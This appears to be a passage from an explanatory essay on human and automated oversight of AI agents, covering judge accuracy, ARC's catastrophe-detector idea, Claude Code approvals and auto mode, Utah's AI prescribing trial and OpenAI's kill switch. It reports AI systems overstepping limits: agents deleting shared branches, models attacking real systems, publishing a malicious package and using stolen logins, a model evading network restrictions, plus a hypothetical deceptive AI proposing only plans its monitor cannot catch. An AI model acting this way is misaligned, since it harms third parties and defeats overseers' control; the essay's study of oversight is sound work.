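In these experiments, a person could recognise the failure on sight or a program could detect it in the text. Jones and colleagues mostly looked for a fixed sentence or a keyword, and Wu and Hilton looked for a single token. These choices are sensible for studying whether an AI reliably avoids a known failure, but they don't test whether an overseer can recognise a catastrophic plan that looks harmless, which an overseer also has to do.

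Angell and colleagues came closer to a real judgement by using another model to identify harmful answers. But detecting rare failures requires an extremely accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a batch of 10,000 harmless ones. Their judge was probably more accurate than this, because when another model, Olmo-3-7B, answered each request 10,000 times, the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests.

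Missed failures are more dangerous. If a judge notices only a fraction c of real failures, N clean tests allow a failure rate of up to

3/(cN).

If a busy analyst would recognise only 1% of the plans that give the warehouse AI permanent control, the bound after a million clean tests would be 300 in a million, or 300,000 such plans in a billion decisions. If the analyst would recognise none of them, c would be zero and the tests would give no bound.

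*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that a stricter judge that also flags borderline cases raises the measured failure rate, sometimes enough for a realistic number of tests to be informative. Christiano's wide margin around catastrophe would help in the same way.

The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build the catastrophe detector that its approach requires. Its default idea is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine a stronger AI's plans. The weaker AI would get more time, question the stronger AI, run its own experiments and flag anything it didn't understand. If the weaker AI had even a small chance of catching each catastrophic plan, good estimates of rare events could still reveal that the stronger AI was deceptive. But a deceptive AI that knew which plans the weaker AI could never catch would propose only those.

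The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave lower priority to finding a useful definition of catastrophe because it thought its estimation methods were more likely to fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the most neglected part of the agenda is now the choice of what to align an AI to. One hope is to look inside the AI and distinguish a plan that looks safe because it is safe from one that the AI chose because it would look safe. The essay says that nobody has yet stated this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

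## How people approve the actions of deployed agents, and what has gone wrong

People who program with AI agents approve or reject the agents' actions many times a day. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Each request is a small version of the overseer's task, because the user has to judge an action before seeing its results.

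### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show poor judgement, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 would do damage, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and someone who never reads them would approve 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the two. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, since users may have become less careful or the agent may have proposed better commands.

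A better measure is how often people reject harmful commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

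The testers had no work of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people usually are. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier blocks dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Even so, if people's oversight were actually good, only a very large bias could explain a result as low as 13.6%.

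Having a person check what the classifier lets through would have helped very little. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116.

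Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different design, so the figure doesn't show that people notice dangerous plans. But people can at least see from a plan what a series of commands is meant to achieve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, when agents work for hours or days, each step can look acceptable even though people would not have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused internal use of one such model after it took unwanted actions, then added a monitor that follows the entire sequence and can stop the session until the user has looked at it.

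Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. New users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. That figure passes 40% after about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

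This suggests some people stop checking each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise edits they can undo, but an interruption may come too late to stop a deletion. These figures don't measure how long people look at a command before approving it, or how many of their interruptions prevent harm.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as damaging a live system. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm, so auto mode may not fully explain the difference, but harm this serious does happen in sessions where people approve the actions.

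### Who could have foreseen the damage?

Anthropic keeps a log of harmful things its agents have done or tried to do inside the company. In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer.

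Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone approved the command. The harm was foreseeable, but the necessary information was split between the user, who knew what they had meant, and the agent, which had the list of branches to be deleted. An approval request that listed the branches and showed that they were on the shared server would probably have prevented the mistake.

In another case, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anyone who knew what the cluster was doing could have foreseen the damage from the commands without understanding why the agent had chosen them.

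The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. An early version still missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history.

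So the classifier was better at predicting what a command would do than at working out what the user wanted. Anthropic says auto mode may be a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Models that discounted signs of the real world

Claude Opus 4.7 destroyed real data during a cybersecurity test in which no person reviewed its actions. Anthropic examined this case and three similar ones in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They also said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

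In a test of Opus 4.7, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and went on to download user data and delete records. The people running the test could have prevented this by checking the connection, and the model had enough information to ask whether it had permission. When Anthropic replayed parts of the test with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

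Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures and thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote.

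Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was acting on real systems but usually didn't while it was pursuing the task, so poor prediction doesn't explain what it did. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result of its actions, without the rest of the session, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the test, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

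Stronger evidence that the systems were real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the session from just before the model committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, the model said they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It reliably gave up the original route only after receiving an explicit message that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

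Christiano's standard for oversight requires the overseer to foresee an action's consequences about as well as the AI can. This is complicated by the fact that Mythos 5's assessment depended on how Anthropic asked. When asked during the session whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% when the question said that its operators would not read the answer. An overseer would have learned more by showing the evidence to a fresh copy of the model. In Christiano's design, where a planner and a supervisor share one network, it may therefore be important that the supervisor doesn't also share the planner's history of working on the task.

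The incidents involved a simple failure of evaluation, because nobody was judging the actions as they happened. Recognising the danger didn't require exceptional foresight. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier.

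Flawed scores in training could also have taught the model to reason this way, but Anthropic found no single cause. Reinforcement learning didn't remove similar reasoning, but it didn't make it more common either, which is some evidence that the scores weren't directly rewarding it.

The Mythos 5 incident therefore looks mainly like a failure of learning. The model had learned to persist with a task and to interpret evidence in ways that let it continue. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which also suggests that the problem comes at least partly from learning.

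The other cases are less clear. Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was authorised to do, and clearer instructions might have prevented that. An unreleased research model did test whether its surroundings were real but misread the results, then broke into unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but did so in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic replayed the session with an option to end a broken task without penalty, the model always took it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The test could easily have included this option.

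Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which came from six of those runs. The incidents were probably rare because the situation that led to them was rare. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so more runs of its existing tests might not have revealed the problem.

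Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time in the same simulation. This result is hard to apply to real systems because the models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

### Starting with acne creams

Oversight can also reduce the damage from mistakes by limiting how much harm one decision can do or how long it takes somebody to correct it. These are the quantities ρ and k in Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings. Utah's trial of AI prescribing limits both, and allows a longer delay only as evidence of safety accumulates.

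Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The trial excludes patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

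Physicians check the prescriptions in three stages. HealthDay and a local radio station, in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, give different timings for the later ones:

| Patients | What physicians check | Timing in HealthDay | Timing in KDXU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription | Before it goes out | Before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Weekly, afterwards | Daily, afterwards |
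| After that | A sample, at least 10% in HealthDay's account | Monthly | Weekly |

Checking a random sample works well for finding repeated mistakes but poorly for finding isolated ones. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a fault affects 20 of them. A random 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one faulty prescription. If only one prescription is wrong, the chance is 10%. A 10% chance of catching the mistake may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that could kill someone. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, so the state learns sooner about any harm that patients notice and report.

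Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two requirements that the app must meet, in addition to reaching a certain number of patients, before it can move to the next stage. Its prescriptions must agree with the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a case that it has to pass to a physician because the drug is unsuitable for the patient.

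The agreement requirement is useful only if the physicians judge independently. A physician who approved prescriptions as readily as Claude Code users approve commands would agree with the app 97% of the time, which is enough to meet the requirement. The agreement rate would be more informative if physicians recorded their own choice before seeing the app's.

The hard-stop requirement is stricter, but its value depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If 10 of the first 100 should and the app catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

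The Utah Office of AI Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it becomes less willing to test a use of AI as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Every prescribing trial so far has excluded controlled substances. The office also writes its agreements with companies so that they gain nothing by sending fewer cases to a person.

An earlier trial lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. After about three months, there had been no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, so this record is only weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own. Utah's medical licensing board objected that the trial put residents at risk, and the state continued it but removed two drugs from the list.

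### Thirty-five seconds after the order

OpenAI has focused on shortening the delay. In September 2026, one of its research models got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before staff shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

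*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI has since introduced. Each research job has its own ID number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a halt, Control Room refuses the job's requests.

The order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. Control Room also doesn't rely on the research job to respond to an order to stop. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that other parts of the job's program may keep running without the model.

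The 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do. In September, deciding was the main difficulty. If staff had again taken two and a half hours to decide, a 35-second halt would have made up less than half a percent of the total delay. Clear rules about who must stop a run, and on what evidence, could reduce the delay more than making the halt instant. OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many halts turn out to be false alarms.

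A fast halt also helps less when the harm happens quickly. The test runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a halt soon after the first suspicious action could have prevented most of what followed. But a command to delete a company's records may finish in a second. Stopping the model afterwards won't restore the records, so a person or a reliable classifier has to judge the command before it runs.
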